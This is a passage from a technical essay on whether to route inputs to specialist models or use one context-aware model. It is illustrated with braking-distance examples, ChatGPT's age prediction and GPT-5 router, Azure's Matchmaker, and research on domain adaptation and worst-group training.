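The signals described so far help to choose among conditions that the designers anticipated. For automated vehicles and other safety-critical systems, engineers write those conditions down as the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers derive this domain from descriptions of the system and its environment, which they produce before training any model. The developers then build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe within the domain. The argument no longer applies outside the domain, even if the vehicle drives well there.

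The vehicle should therefore detect when it leaves the domain, but again it cannot do this if its inputs are identical inside and outside the domain. Suppose the domain excludes roads with a friction coefficient below 0.3, so the diesel spill, at 0.2, lies outside it. If the spill looks like an ordinary wet patch on camera, the car cannot detect that it has left the domain until it brakes and takes 102 m to stop.

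Designers can avoid this by defining the domain using conditions the car can measure. To keep the car off ice, for example, they could exclude all driving below 3 °C. The car could easily check this limit, but it would also have to stay off many dry roads in winter, and the limit would not keep it off diesel. A domain that is easy to monitor may therefore be more restrictive than safety requires and still permit some dangerous conditions.

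Staying inside the domain doesn't guarantee a suitable model either. Besides the rare European sign with too few training images, Hodge and colleagues describe a sign that the model failed to learn under the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that compares new images with the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the rare sign. It would probably miss the unlearned one, because the training data contains similar images and the error comes from the model rather than from an unfamiliar context.

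The domain may also be incomplete because the designers knew too little about the environment. Hodge and colleagues mention heavier rain or fog than expected, and deployments whose environment was underspecified or unknown at design time. Their remedy includes monitoring for conditions that break the safety case's assumptions and a plan for responding to alarms. For full automation (level 5), the domain is the whole world, so the designers cannot disclaim responsibility for a condition by saying it falls outside the domain. Every unforeseen condition is then a gap in the training data or the model.

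### Inferring a user's age

Some contexts are easy to measure, but only by asking people for information they may not want to give. One example is HIV status, which defined some of the patient groups in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study. Age is less sensitive, but reliable proof of it usually involves an identity document or a picture of the user's face.

OpenAI's ChatGPT treats teenagers differently from adults, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how the company estimates which users are teenagers. A model examines how long an account has existed, when the user is typically active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. When the company has incomplete information or isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings.

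Since August 2026, ChatGPT's age prediction has determined which version of the product a user gets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an account that appears to belong to someone under 18 switches automatically to a teen version, which restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play and offers more help with studying. The system resembles a router, but it chooses between two configurations of a product rather than between separately trained specialists. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model.

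OpenAI gives no error rate in any of its three accounts. The only published figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million users each week are under 18, so about 12 million would be misclassified if the rate applied to all of them. It may not, since users who give their true age at registration don't depend on the prediction. The figure is also a second-hand account of internal results and predates the teen version.

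Even if the error rate for minors is accurate, it covers only one of the two possible errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system placed some adults in teen mode, but doesn't give a number. The number matters because adults greatly outnumber minors. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and that the system misclassifies 12% of the minors and 5% of the adults. Teen mode would then contain 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be adults.

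The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would recognise teenagers who had registered as adults. Fowler (2026) reports the results for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to teen mode. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

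The test doesn't provide an error rate, because neither report of it gives the number of adult-registered accounts involved. The testers were imitating teenagers and may not have reproduced the daily rhythm or long-term habits that the prediction relies on. A week may also be too short to collect enough evidence, though a real 13-year-old would have spent that week without the extra protections.

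The result also shows a different obstacle from the identical road surfaces. The user's stated age was in the conversation and affected the chatbot's reply, but the classification didn't change. OpenAI's stated policy is to prefer the safer version in cases of doubt, and a user who repeatedly gives an age of 13 would seem to be such a case, even though the claim might be false, a joke or part of a story.

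Adults can leave teen mode by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI states that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Some users in TechRadar's report still regard the check as an invasion of privacy. For users who accept it, verification replaces a weak signal with a much stronger one, and OpenAI no longer needs to predict their age.

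OpenAI probably learns much less from user corrections about teenagers it classifies as adults than about adults it classifies as teenagers. An adult in teen mode has a reason to prove their age, but a teenager in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake, so corrections will come mostly from adults. If OpenAI judged its system by these corrections, it could reduce complaints by classifying more users as adults, and the additional teenagers it missed would not appear in the data.

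## Choosing a specialist in use and the cost of a wrong choice

Any router that relies on imperfect signals will sometimes choose the wrong specialist, just as ChatGPT's age prediction sometimes gives a user the wrong version. Specialists are still worthwhile if the gain from right choices outweighs the loss from wrong ones and from conditions that no specialist fits (premise 5).

### The break-even misrouting rate

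Let G be the amount by which the right specialist's expected error is lower than the shared model's, and L the amount by which the wrong specialist's is higher. If the router misroutes a share m of the inputs, specialists lower the average error by (1 − m)·G − m·L. This is positive when

m < G / (G + L)

If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the router can be wrong up to half the time before the losses outweigh the gains. If a wrong choice loses nine times as much, the limit is 10%.

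For stops from 20 m/s, let p be the share of wet roads and δ the gap of 21.8 m between the two average distances. The shared model's prediction is pδ too long on a dry road and (1 − p)δ too short on a wet one. Its average squared error, leaving out the noise that affects every model equally, is

(1 − p)·p²δ² + p·(1 − p)²δ² = p(1 − p)δ²

The right specialist has no such error, so G is also p(1 − p)δ². The wrong specialist's squared error is δ², so L is δ² − p(1 − p)δ². G and L therefore add up to δ², and if the misrouting rate is the same on both surfaces, the break-even rate is p(1 − p). With 20% wet stops, G is 76 m², L is 401 m² and the break-even rate is 16%. If the misrouting rates differ, the same limit applies to the overall rate, because both wrong specialists are off by the same distance.

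A larger gap δ between regimes raises the gain from a right choice and the loss from a wrong one in the same proportion, so the router's maximum acceptable error rate doesn't depend on δ.

For a regime that makes up only 2% of the stops, the break-even rate is about 2%. The road-authority report from the earlier example is wrong 5% of the time, so it is no longer accurate enough. A router that follows it has a typical error of 7.7 m, compared with 6.7 m for the shared model. Most of the router's mistakes are dry stops sent to the wet-road specialist, because most stops are dry.

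A router that is wrong less often than the overall break-even rate can still do worse than the shared model in one regime. When 20% of stops are on wet roads, the break-even rate is 64% for wet roads alone but only 4% for dry roads, where the shared model is already fairly accurate. A router that is wrong 10% of the time on both surfaces reduces the overall error but raises the average squared error on dry roads from 19 to 48 m², again excluding noise.

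These limits assume that each specialist predicts its own regime's average exactly. A specialist with few training examples doesn't, which lowers G and raises L.

### Weighting the specialists

A router that gives a probability for each regime can average the specialists' predictions, weighted by those probabilities, as the gate in a mixture of experts does. If the probability of a wet road is q, picking the specialist for the more likely regime gives an expected squared error of min(q, 1 − q)δ². The weighted average gives q(1 − q)δ², which is never larger. Averaging halves the error at q = 0.5 and makes almost no difference when q is near 0 or 1.

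When only 2% of stops are on wet roads, a "wet" report raises the probability of a wet road to just 28%. The weighted prediction therefore moves 28% of the way towards the wet-road average, and its typical error over all stops is 6.6 m. The report makes predictions worse if the router always follows it, but improves them slightly if the router uses it to weight the specialists.

This requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the stops to which the router gives a 30% chance of a wet road really are wet. If the router uses r when the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

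δ²·[q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]

A hard choice sets r to 0 or 1. A router that assigns 99% probability to a specialist when it should assign 70% is close to making a hard choice, so it loses almost all the benefit of weighting.

Calibration can also fail because the weather changes. Suppose the router learned its weights when 20% of stops were wet, and a rainy season raises the share to 60%. Its weights for the wet-road specialist are now too low after either report, and its typical error is 8.0 m, compared with 7.7 m from always using the specialist that matches the report.

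### When an average is unsafe

Squared error is the same for a prediction that is 10 m too long and one that is 10 m too short. When a car uses the prediction to keep its distance, the first error is much more acceptable than the second.

If underestimating the stopping distance by a metre is penalised 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by a metre, the best prediction is the distance that only 5% of stops exceed. When 20% of stops are wet and there is no information about the road, this distance is 55 m. The weighted average is 33.5 m, and about 39% of all stops exceed it.

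A router that has to pick a single specialist should also consider how much harm each wrong choice would do. Suppose that wrongly choosing the dry-road specialist does 19 times as much harm as wrongly choosing the wet-road one. The router should then choose the wet-road specialist whenever the probability of a wet road exceeds 5%. It will misroute many dry stops by design, so its misrouting rate is a poor measure of its quality.

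Averaging specialists' actions can be worse than averaging their predictions. If one specialist steers left of an obstacle and another steers right, the average of the two actions steers into it.

### Guarantees when the proportions are unknown

The rainy season was a problem because the weights depended on how common each regime had been. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) asked whether one rule for combining specialists could work for every possible mixture of known conditions. They assumed k data sources, where each source i has a known input distribution Dᵢ(x) and a specialist hᵢ whose expected loss on that source is at most ε.

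A fixed average of the specialists can fail badly even if each one is perfect on its own source. In one example, there are two inputs, a and b, with correct outputs 1 and 0. The first source contains only a, and its specialist always outputs 1. The second contains only b, and its specialist always outputs 0. On an equal mixture of the two sources, an average that gives the first specialist weight z is off by 1 − z on a and by z on b, so its mean error is ½ for every z.

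The alternative is to let the weights depend on the input:

h(x) = Σᵢ zᵢDᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ(x)

A specialist gets more weight on inputs that are common in its own source. In the example, this rule always uses the right specialist and makes no errors. If z equals the true proportions of the sources, each specialist's weight is the probability that x came from its source, by Bayes' rule.

When the proportions are known, the bound follows directly from convexity. For a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so the combined loss is at most the average of the specialists' losses on their own sources, which is at most ε.

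Some fixed z achieves almost the same limit for every mixture. A fixed-point theorem shows that there is a z for which the combined rule has nearly the same loss on every source. On a mixture with proportions z, the rule's loss is the average of those nearly equal losses, and by the previous argument it is at most ε. Each of them must then be at most about ε, and so must the loss on any other mixture. Equal weights, the obvious choice when the proportions are unknown, guarantee only a loss of at most kε.

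The proof shows that a suitable z exists but not how to find it. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give an algorithm that searches for weights that equalise the losses on the sources. They don't prove that it always finds the best weights, but it did in their experiments, and a user can check the result. The rule also needs estimates of Dᵢ(x), which are hard to obtain for images or text. A classifier trained to recognise which source an input came from can supply the same weights indirectly.

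Mansour and colleagues also assume that a given input has the same correct output in every source. For wet and dry roads, this assumption fails if speed is the only input, but holds if friction is also an input. With speed alone, the two sources have the same distribution of inputs, so the rule reduces to a fixed average of the two specialists.

Hoffman and colleagues extend the theory to sources in which the same input has different output distributions, but for regression their bound gets weaker as those distributions move further apart. Wet and dry stopping distances from 20 m/s are so far apart relative to the noise that the bound is hardly lower than the largest possible loss.

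### Routing each input to one model

Running every specialist on every input takes a lot of compute if the specialists are large language models. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025) therefore adapts the theory to a router that sends each input to a single model. Its guarantee again covers any mixture of the source domains, even when the proportions are unknown.

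In *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, an earlier workshop version, Dann, Mansour and colleagues first choose the best available model for each domain as its expert and score every expert's answer to every training prompt. They then describe the training as a game between two players. One player repeatedly puts more weight on the domains where the router falls furthest short of a benchmark, and the other adjusts the router to do better on the reweighted data. The final router is the average over all rounds.

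The theory measures regret, which is how far the router's average score falls below that of the best single model for the mixture. The bound says that this regret is at most that of a system that knows each input's domain and always uses the domain's expert, plus two terms for estimation error. One shrinks with the number of training rounds. The main part of the other is roughly

√(Σᵢ λᵢ²·log|F| / nᵢ)

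where λᵢ is the share of domain i in use, nᵢ is its number of training examples and |F| is the number of routers the method can choose from. If all inputs come from a domain with 200 examples, this term is twice as large as for a domain with 800. Rare regimes therefore have the weakest guarantee.

The workshop experiments used five sets of prompts and the answers of 11 open language models, scored by their overlap with reference answers. Dann and colleagues compared routers trained with adaptive domain weights to routers trained with fixed equal weights. The table shows the shortfall on the least favourable mixture, averaged over five runs (lower is better). The loss and benchmark are chosen in training. Option A compares the router with the best expert for each prompt, and option B compares it with the expert for the prompt's domain.

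| Shortfall behind | Loss and benchmark in training | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert per prompt | Linear, A | 4.60 | 4.28 |
| Best expert per prompt | Linear, B | 4.60 | 7.09 |
| Best expert per prompt | Logarithmic, A | 2.70 | 2.37 |
| Best expert per prompt | Logarithmic, B | 7.90 | 7.84 |
| Domain's expert | Linear, A | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| Domain's expert | Linear, B | 1.64 | 1.08 |
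| Domain's expert | Logarithmic, A | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Domain's expert | Logarithmic, B | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Adaptive weights helped in seven of the eight comparisons and hurt in one. Some of the improvements are tiny, and the workshop paper gives no margins of error. The choice of loss and benchmark often mattered more than the adaptive weights. The negative values mean the router did better than the domain's own expert, which is possible because another model sometimes answers a particular prompt better.

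Neither the 2008 theory nor this work compares specialists with a shared model trained on all the data. The guarantees limit how much a system loses by not knowing the mixture, but using specialists may have been a poor choice in the first place. The guarantees also don't cover conditions outside the known sources. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012) extends the earlier theory to such conditions, but any such guarantee must depend on how far the new condition is from the known ones. All these results concern averages over inputs, regardless of their order, so a router that changes specialist at every input counts the same as one that changes once a day.

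### Matchmaker: a model for every batch

*Matchmaker* (Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to choose among stored models in a large commercial system, Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The researchers studied two models. One, called Scouts, predicts whether a particular team is responsible for a network fault, and the other predicts whether a new virtual machine will use a lot of processor time. Engineers retrained Scouts every week and the processor model every day, but accuracy still sometimes fell by as much as 40% after events such as system upgrades or changes in customer behaviour.

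Matchmaker trains a separate model on each batch of data and keeps the last seven. A batch covers a week for Scouts and a day for the processor model. For every new input, Matchmaker ranks these seven batches in two ways.

The first ranking deals with covariate shift by favoring batches whose inputs are similar to the new one. Matchmaker trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on all the batches together. Each tree sorts the new input into a leaf, one of the tree's end points, and ranks the batches by how many of their examples fall into the same leaf.

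The second ranking deals with concept shift. The new input has no label yet, so Matchmaker assumes that the latest labelled batch reflects the current relation between inputs and outcomes. It ranks the stored models by how well they predict that batch's labels, and always puts the model trained on that batch first.

A Borda count combines the two rankings. Each batch gets one point for every batch below it in each ranking. If the rankings are A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D, then A gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, C gets 4, B gets 3 and D gets none, so the model trained on batch A makes the prediction. The same method merges the rankings from the individual trees. Most of the computation happens in advance and only one model runs, so predictions were faster than with AUE, a method that averages seven models. They were eight times as fast for Scouts and four times as fast for the processor model.

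Compared with the models in use, Matchmaker improved accuracy by up to 14% for Scouts and reduced average operating costs by 18%. For the processor model, it improved accuracy by up to 2% and reduced average operating costs by 1%. On average, however, the existing processor model was slightly more accurate than Matchmaker, which had lower costs only because the two kinds of error cost different amounts.

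The 18% reduction in cost also overstates the benefit of routing. On the study's scale, the average cost was 1.91 for the Scouts model in use, 1.57 for Matchmaker, and 1.66 for a single model trained on the last seven weeks together. Most of the reduction was therefore available without routing, and the remaining difference of 0.09 is small compared with the standard errors of about 0.24. The second ranking also added little, raising accuracy from 0.890 with the random forest alone to 0.892 with both rankings.

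The batches are also grouped by date rather than by regime. A week of faults may contain several conditions, and a condition that last occurred eight weeks ago has no model left. Mallick and colleagues tried keeping 3, 7, 11 or 15 weeks, and accuracy stayed at 0.89 or 0.90. If old conditions had often returned after long gaps, a longer memory should have helped more. They considered grouping the data by similarity but left this for later work, partly because more uniform training data might lead to overfitting.

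In 2022 the team was deploying Matchmaker for Scouts. It kept the existing system for the processor model because it judged the gain too small.

### Switching too often

A router whose probabilities stay close to the threshold may switch back and forth at every input. For a system that only makes predictions, the harm is usually limited to the wrong choices and the time spent loading another model. If each switch does S units of harm and the right specialist adds G units of benefit per input, a switch is worthwhile only if the system then stays with the new specialist for more than S/G inputs.

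Switching is more dangerous when a model's output affects its later inputs, as in a controller. A well-known result in control theory is that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if either controller alone would keep it stable.

A simple artificial example shows how. Suppose a lane-keeping system has to remove two errors, the car's sideways offset a and its heading error b. At each step, the first controller sets a to 2b and b to 0, while the second sets b to 2a and a to 0. Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, for example, the first controller produces an offset of 2 and removes it in the next step. If the system instead alternates between the controllers, the offset of 2 becomes a heading error of 4, then an offset of 8, then a heading error of 16. The error grows because each controller turns one kind of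 error into twice as much of the other, and the system switches before the same controller can remove it in the next step.

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period after each switch during which the system may not switch again. Two steps are enough in this example. More generally, suppose the error under every controller after t steps is at most C·rᵗ times its initial size, where r is below 1 and C allows for temporary growth. If the system stays with each controller until C·rᵗ is less than 1, the error is smaller at every switch than at the one before. With C = 4 and r = 0.8, this takes seven steps.

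A dwell time also prolongs mistakes. The probability filter in the earlier braking example switched falsely about once in 500 dry stops and usually corrected the error at the next stop. A minimum dwell of five stops would raise the share of dry stops sent to the wrong specialist from about 0.2% to about 1%. Real changes in conditions can also end before the dwell time does. If a wet road has an 8% chance of drying between stops, 28% of wet spells last fewer than five stops.

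When one error is much worse than the other, the delay before switching can apply in one direction only. A car could switch to the wet-road specialist at once and return to the dry-road specialist only after several clearly dry stops.

### Conditions that no specialist fits

As with the diesel spill, a router will assign unfamiliar conditions to a known regime unless the system has a separate test for them. If that test flags an input, the system can fall back on the shared model, weight all the specialists equally, decline to predict, or ask a person.

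The table compares the available predictions for a stop from 20 m/s on two surfaces that neither specialist has trained on. The true average stopping distances are 37 m on the half-dry road and 102 m on the diesel spill.

| Response | Prediction | Half-dry road | Diesel spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-road specialist | 29 m | 8 m short | 73 m short |
| Shared model | 33 m | 4 m short | 68 m short |
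| Equal average | 40 m | 3 m long | 62 m short |
| Wet-road specialist | 51 m | 14 m long | 51 m short |

The shared model and the equal average both do well on the half-dry road because it lies between the known conditions, but neither is useful on diesel. An average of specialists, whatever its weights, can't predict a longer distance than the longest one a specialist predicts.

The shared model gives the best single prediction if the proportions of wet and dry roads are the same as in the training data. If nothing is known about the proportions, an equal average of the wet and dry specialists' predictions is the cautious choice, because it is at most 11 m off on either familiar surface, while the shared model can be 17.5 m off.

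Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, apply similar caution to language models. These models often learn shortcuts that fail on data from other sources, such as treating two sentences that share many words as having the same meaning. Honda and colleagues train a mixture of experts in the last layer of a network, with a penalty that encourages the gate to send different inputs to different experts, so that each expert relies on different features. When the data may have shifted, they stop relying on the gate's weights and combine the experts pessimistically, to limit the loss if some features have become misleading. They report much better accuracy under such shifts. They also found that changes in the gate's weights can indicate a shift, which would let a system use the pessimistic rule only when needed. But the approach requires at least some experts to rely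 on features that still work, and a braking system trained only on wet and dry roads has no experience of roads covered in diesel.

Declining to predict, or abstention, makes sense when the expected loss from a prediction is greater than the loss from going without one. A moving car can't do nothing, so it needs an action that is safe without an accurate prediction, such as slowing down. If it slowed to 14 m/s, it would stop on the diesel in about 51 m, the distance the wet-road specialist predicts for 20 m/s.

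Scouts' standard practice was to hand over to human experts when accuracy in a weekly batch fell below 75% of the maximum possible. The model returned only after three acceptable batches in a row, so the dwell time applied only to switching back. People were more accurate than an unstable model, but they were slower and cost more, and Matchmaker saved money largely by making these handovers rarer. A handover based on accuracy also comes late, because the correct labels can take up to a week to arrive. Referring decisions to people is also hard to scale. In a system that makes a million predictions a day, referring 1% of them would mean 10,000 human decisions daily.

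The person may also lack the missing information, if all they have is the same night-time picture.

None of these fallbacks helps unless the system detects that the condition is new. Matchmaker doesn't test for this, and Mallick and colleagues accept that accuracy will drop when a new condition first appears. Where that drop would be unacceptable, it seems sensible to keep a shared model for conditions between the known ones and a safe action for conditions beyond them.

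### Routing between models in ChatGPT

The most widely used router of this kind was probably the one OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT with GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 7 August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5, the company kept training the router on how often users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct.

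The reasoning model can also answer easy questions, so these models are not specialists for different operating regimes. The router is meant to save time and money. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) describe the general aim as sending each prompt to the smallest model that can handle it. They also address the practical problem of new models appearing after the router has been trained.

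Suppose each question sent to the fast model instead of the reasoning model saves c, and each bad answer from the fast model causes a loss of h. Routing is then better than using the reasoning model for everything as long as the share of the fast model's answers that are bad is below c/h. If the loss from a bad answer is 20 times the saving from using the fast model, the limit is 5%. OpenAI and the user may prefer different limits, because OpenAI receives much of the saving while the user bears most of the loss.

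User feedback is lopsided, as it was for age prediction, because people notice a slow answer but may not notice a plausible wrong one from the fast model.

Five days after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for disappointing answers. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). On 11 December 2025, it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, and made the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money.

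For other users, automatic switching gradually became optional. By GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported that the setting had moved to a configuration menu. According to a later OpenAI help page, from the period of GPT-6 Sol, the fast mode on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to a higher level of thinking for complex requests, even if the user asks it to think harder. It can still switch automatically for safety.

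This history doesn't show that routing gave worse answers than a single model would have. None of OpenAI's accounts gives a misrouting rate, and the change for free users replaced the router with the cheaper model, not the better one. The history does show drawbacks that the break-even formula omits unless L includes them. Users found the choice of model hard to understand, and switching models mid-conversation could alter the tone. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it brought the fast and thinking modes closer together, explaining that more effort should feel like the same model taking longer, not like a switch to another mode. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had already announced plans to combine the separate models into one.

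## One model that takes the context into account

The argument for splitting compares specialists with a shared model that doesn't know the context. But a router has to get information about the context from somewhere, and a single model could use the same information. All five premises could therefore be true and one model might still do as well. This objection makes four claims:

1. Any signal that helps a router choose a specialist can also be an input to a single model.
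2. A single model with that input can make every prediction the specialists make.
3. Training on all the data finds such a model at least as reliably as separate training finds good specialists.
4. Accuracy is all that matters in choosing between the two designs.

A single model can probably use any signal that a router can, even one from a sensor added after training. The model has no data showing what the new sensor's readings mean, but an engineer can write a rule that treats every friction reading below 0.55 as a wet road. That rule could send those cases to the wet-road specialist, or it could set the wet-or-dry input of a single model trained on stops labelled wet or dry.

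A single model can reproduce all the specialists only if it has enough capacity. In Seto and colleagues' phone-book experiment, a small transformer couldn't memorise two books accurately, but two copies of it could when each was given one book. A larger model solves this problem, but usually the whole model runs for every prediction, whereas a router runs only one small specialist.

The claim about training is the most doubtful. One network beat the correct specialists on street scenes in bad weather, but in a small clinical study, black women got better predictions from their own model than from a single model that received sex and race. If a condition makes up only 1% of the examples, getting it right does little to reduce the average error that training minimises.

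The choice between the two designs also depends on how easy it is to test the system, update it and find its faults. Specialists can have an advantage here even when both designs make the same predictions.

### The context as an input

The simplest design adds the context to the model's inputs, but the model has to be able to use it properly. Suppose half the stops are from 10 m/s and half from 20 m/s, and 20% are wet at both speeds. A model that adds a fixed number of metres for a wet road will add 13.7 m, although water adds 5.5 m at the lower speed and 21.8 m at the higher one. Its wet-road predictions are 6.6 m too long from 10 m/s and 6.6 m too short from 20 m/s.

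Letting the context change how the model uses speed works better. In the formula k·v², the context can set k, which is 0.073 on a dry road and 0.127 on a wet one. From 20 m/s, this model predicts 29.1 m and 51.0 m, the same distances as the two specialists.

A model that receives the friction coefficient and has the form v²/(2μg) is also right on the half-dry road and the diesel spill, although it was trained on neither. A flexible network is not guaranteed to be right on either. If its predictions followed a straight line through the two friction values in its training data, it would predict 40 m on the half-dry road, which is 3 m too long, and 66 m on diesel, which is 36 m too short. Both predictions are still better than either specialist's.

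In a neural network, a small second network can turn the context into a scale and a shift for each internal feature and leave the other weights alone. Drenkow and colleagues instead let the context, a number c from 0 to 1, determine all the weights:

θ(c) = (1 − c)²·θ₀ + 2c(1 − c)·θ_b + c²·θ₁

Three stored sets of weights provide a network for every value of c. Each training step draws a random c, prepares a batch of images to match it, and updates the weights. This method suits gradual changes such as a drying road, but its gains over an ordinary model were small.

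The same distinction applies in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error. An ordinary policy π(s) chooses an action from the current state s, while a context-aware policy π(s, c) also receives characteristics of the environment, c. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a context-aware policy can learn to act optimally in every environment, not just on average. It lists as open problems how to learn from different kinds of context and how to design networks that use them.

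### Inferring the context from recent inputs

If nobody measures the context, recent inputs may reveal it. Suppose drivers slow down in the rain, braking from an average of 18 m/s on wet roads and 22 m/s on dry ones, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s on both. A single stop from 20 m/s is equally likely on either surface, so the best prediction of its stopping distance is still 33.5 m. But if the previous ten stops in the same weather averaged 18 m/s, the probability of a wet road rises from 20% to 97%, and the best prediction rises to 50.4 m. The model needs only the earlier speeds for this, not the measured distances, but the speeds help only because drivers slow down in the rain.

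This kind of inference also takes time to adjust after a change. Suppose the last ten stops include five from before the rain, averaging 22 m/s, and five from after it, averaging 18 m/s. The two sets of evidence cancel out, so the model predicts a stop in only 33.5 m on a wet road.

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a model specifically to make such inferences. One of their examples is a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a" depending on the writer. No model that sees only this character can be right for both writers, but 50 characters from the same person can settle the question. Training repeats four steps:

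1. Pick a writer, or more generally a group, and draw K labelled examples.
2. Use the K inputs, without their labels, to compute adapted parameters θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ).
3. Predict the K outcomes with θ′ and compare the predictions with the labels.
4. Change both θ, the original parameters, and φ, the parameters of the adaptation rule, to reduce the loss.

In symbols, the method minimises the average over groups of

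(1/K)·Σₖ ℓ(g(xₖ; θ′), yₖ)

where g is the prediction model and ℓ the loss. In use, the system adapts to a batch of unlabelled inputs and then predicts.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptation rules. One summarises the batch as an average vector and gives it to the model as an extra input. Another takes a gradient step on a loss learned by a small network. The third and simplest recomputes the averages and variances that the model uses to standardise its internal features. The table shows the simplest rule's accuracy in per cent on the worst test group, with and without the special training.

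| Data | Shared model | Recomputed statistics | Recomputed statistics with special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 74.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| Handwriting of new users | 62.9 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with new kinds of damage | 49.6 | 62.5 | 71.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet with new kinds of damage | 19.3 | 23.9 | 27.7 |

Average accuracy also rose, by 1.7 to 11.1 points over the shared model. When inputs arrived one at a time, two of the rules came close to their full accuracy after about 10 rotated digits or 25 damaged photographs. Zhang and colleagues chose these data sets because adaptation seemed likely to help, so the gains don't show how often adaptation helps on other data.

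*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to predict each outcome from the current input and all the earlier inputs in the sequence, rather than a summary of them. Each training sequence comes from a single environment. The paper proves that, under ideal training, this model matches the shared model when it has no context, and matches the environment's own model when it has unlimited context that contains enough information to identify what matters about the environment.

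Their experiments agree with this theory on only two of four data sets. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in new environments. For the last column, they trained the transformer on sequences that mixed environments.

| Data | Shared model | Transformer, no context | Transformer, 25 earlier inputs | Mixed training, 25 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
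| Rotated digits | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 92.6 |
| Tumour images from hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Damaged photographs | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

On handwriting and rotated digits, the transformer's advantage appears only with context and depends on training with one environment at a time. On tumour images, it was 23 points more accurate than the shared model before it had seen any context, and context then lowered its accuracy slightly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the 23-point gain comes from better image features, produced by training on sequences. Inferring the hospital from context can't explain the gain, and neither can the architecture alone, because the same transformer trained without context reached only 50.1%.

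Both studies drew all the context from a single environment, so they don't measure how long the model takes to adjust after the environment changes. They do show an advantage over specialists, because the model can adapt to a new writer, who has no specialist, using that writer's unlabelled characters.

A developer can check in advance whether recent inputs are likely to help. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that two conditions are necessary:

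- Recent inputs say more about the environment than the current input does on its own.
- Knowing the environment improves the prediction for a given input.

The conditions are also sufficient if the recent inputs identify the environment completely. A developer can test the conditions by training models with and without the extra information and comparing their accuracy. Pure covariate shift fails the second condition. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single picture almost always reveals its style, so further pictures add nothing. In OfficeHome, further pictures helped identify the style, but knowing the style didn't help to recognise the object.

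The second condition matters just as much for specialists. If adding the regime as an input doesn't improve a sufficiently flexible model, then routing every input to the correct specialist wouldn't improve on that model either, except when model capacity is limited.

### Training for the worst regime

When the context can't be observed or inferred, one option is to limit the damage in the worst regime. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the largest expected loss in any group:

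min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

The training data need group labels, but the model doesn't receive a group label when it is used. Its expected loss on any mixture of the groups, whatever their proportions, is at most its expected loss on the worst group.

For a stop from 20 m/s, the prediction from speed alone that minimizes worst-group error is the midpoint, 40 m, which is 10.9 m off on either road. Its typical error, including noise, is 12.5 m, compared with 10.6 m for the shared model. But if a rainy season raises the share of wet stops to 60%, its typical error stays at 12.5 m, while the old shared model's rises to 15.1 m. A model that also receives friction avoids this compromise and predicts 29.1 m on the dry road and 51.0 m on the wet road under either objective.

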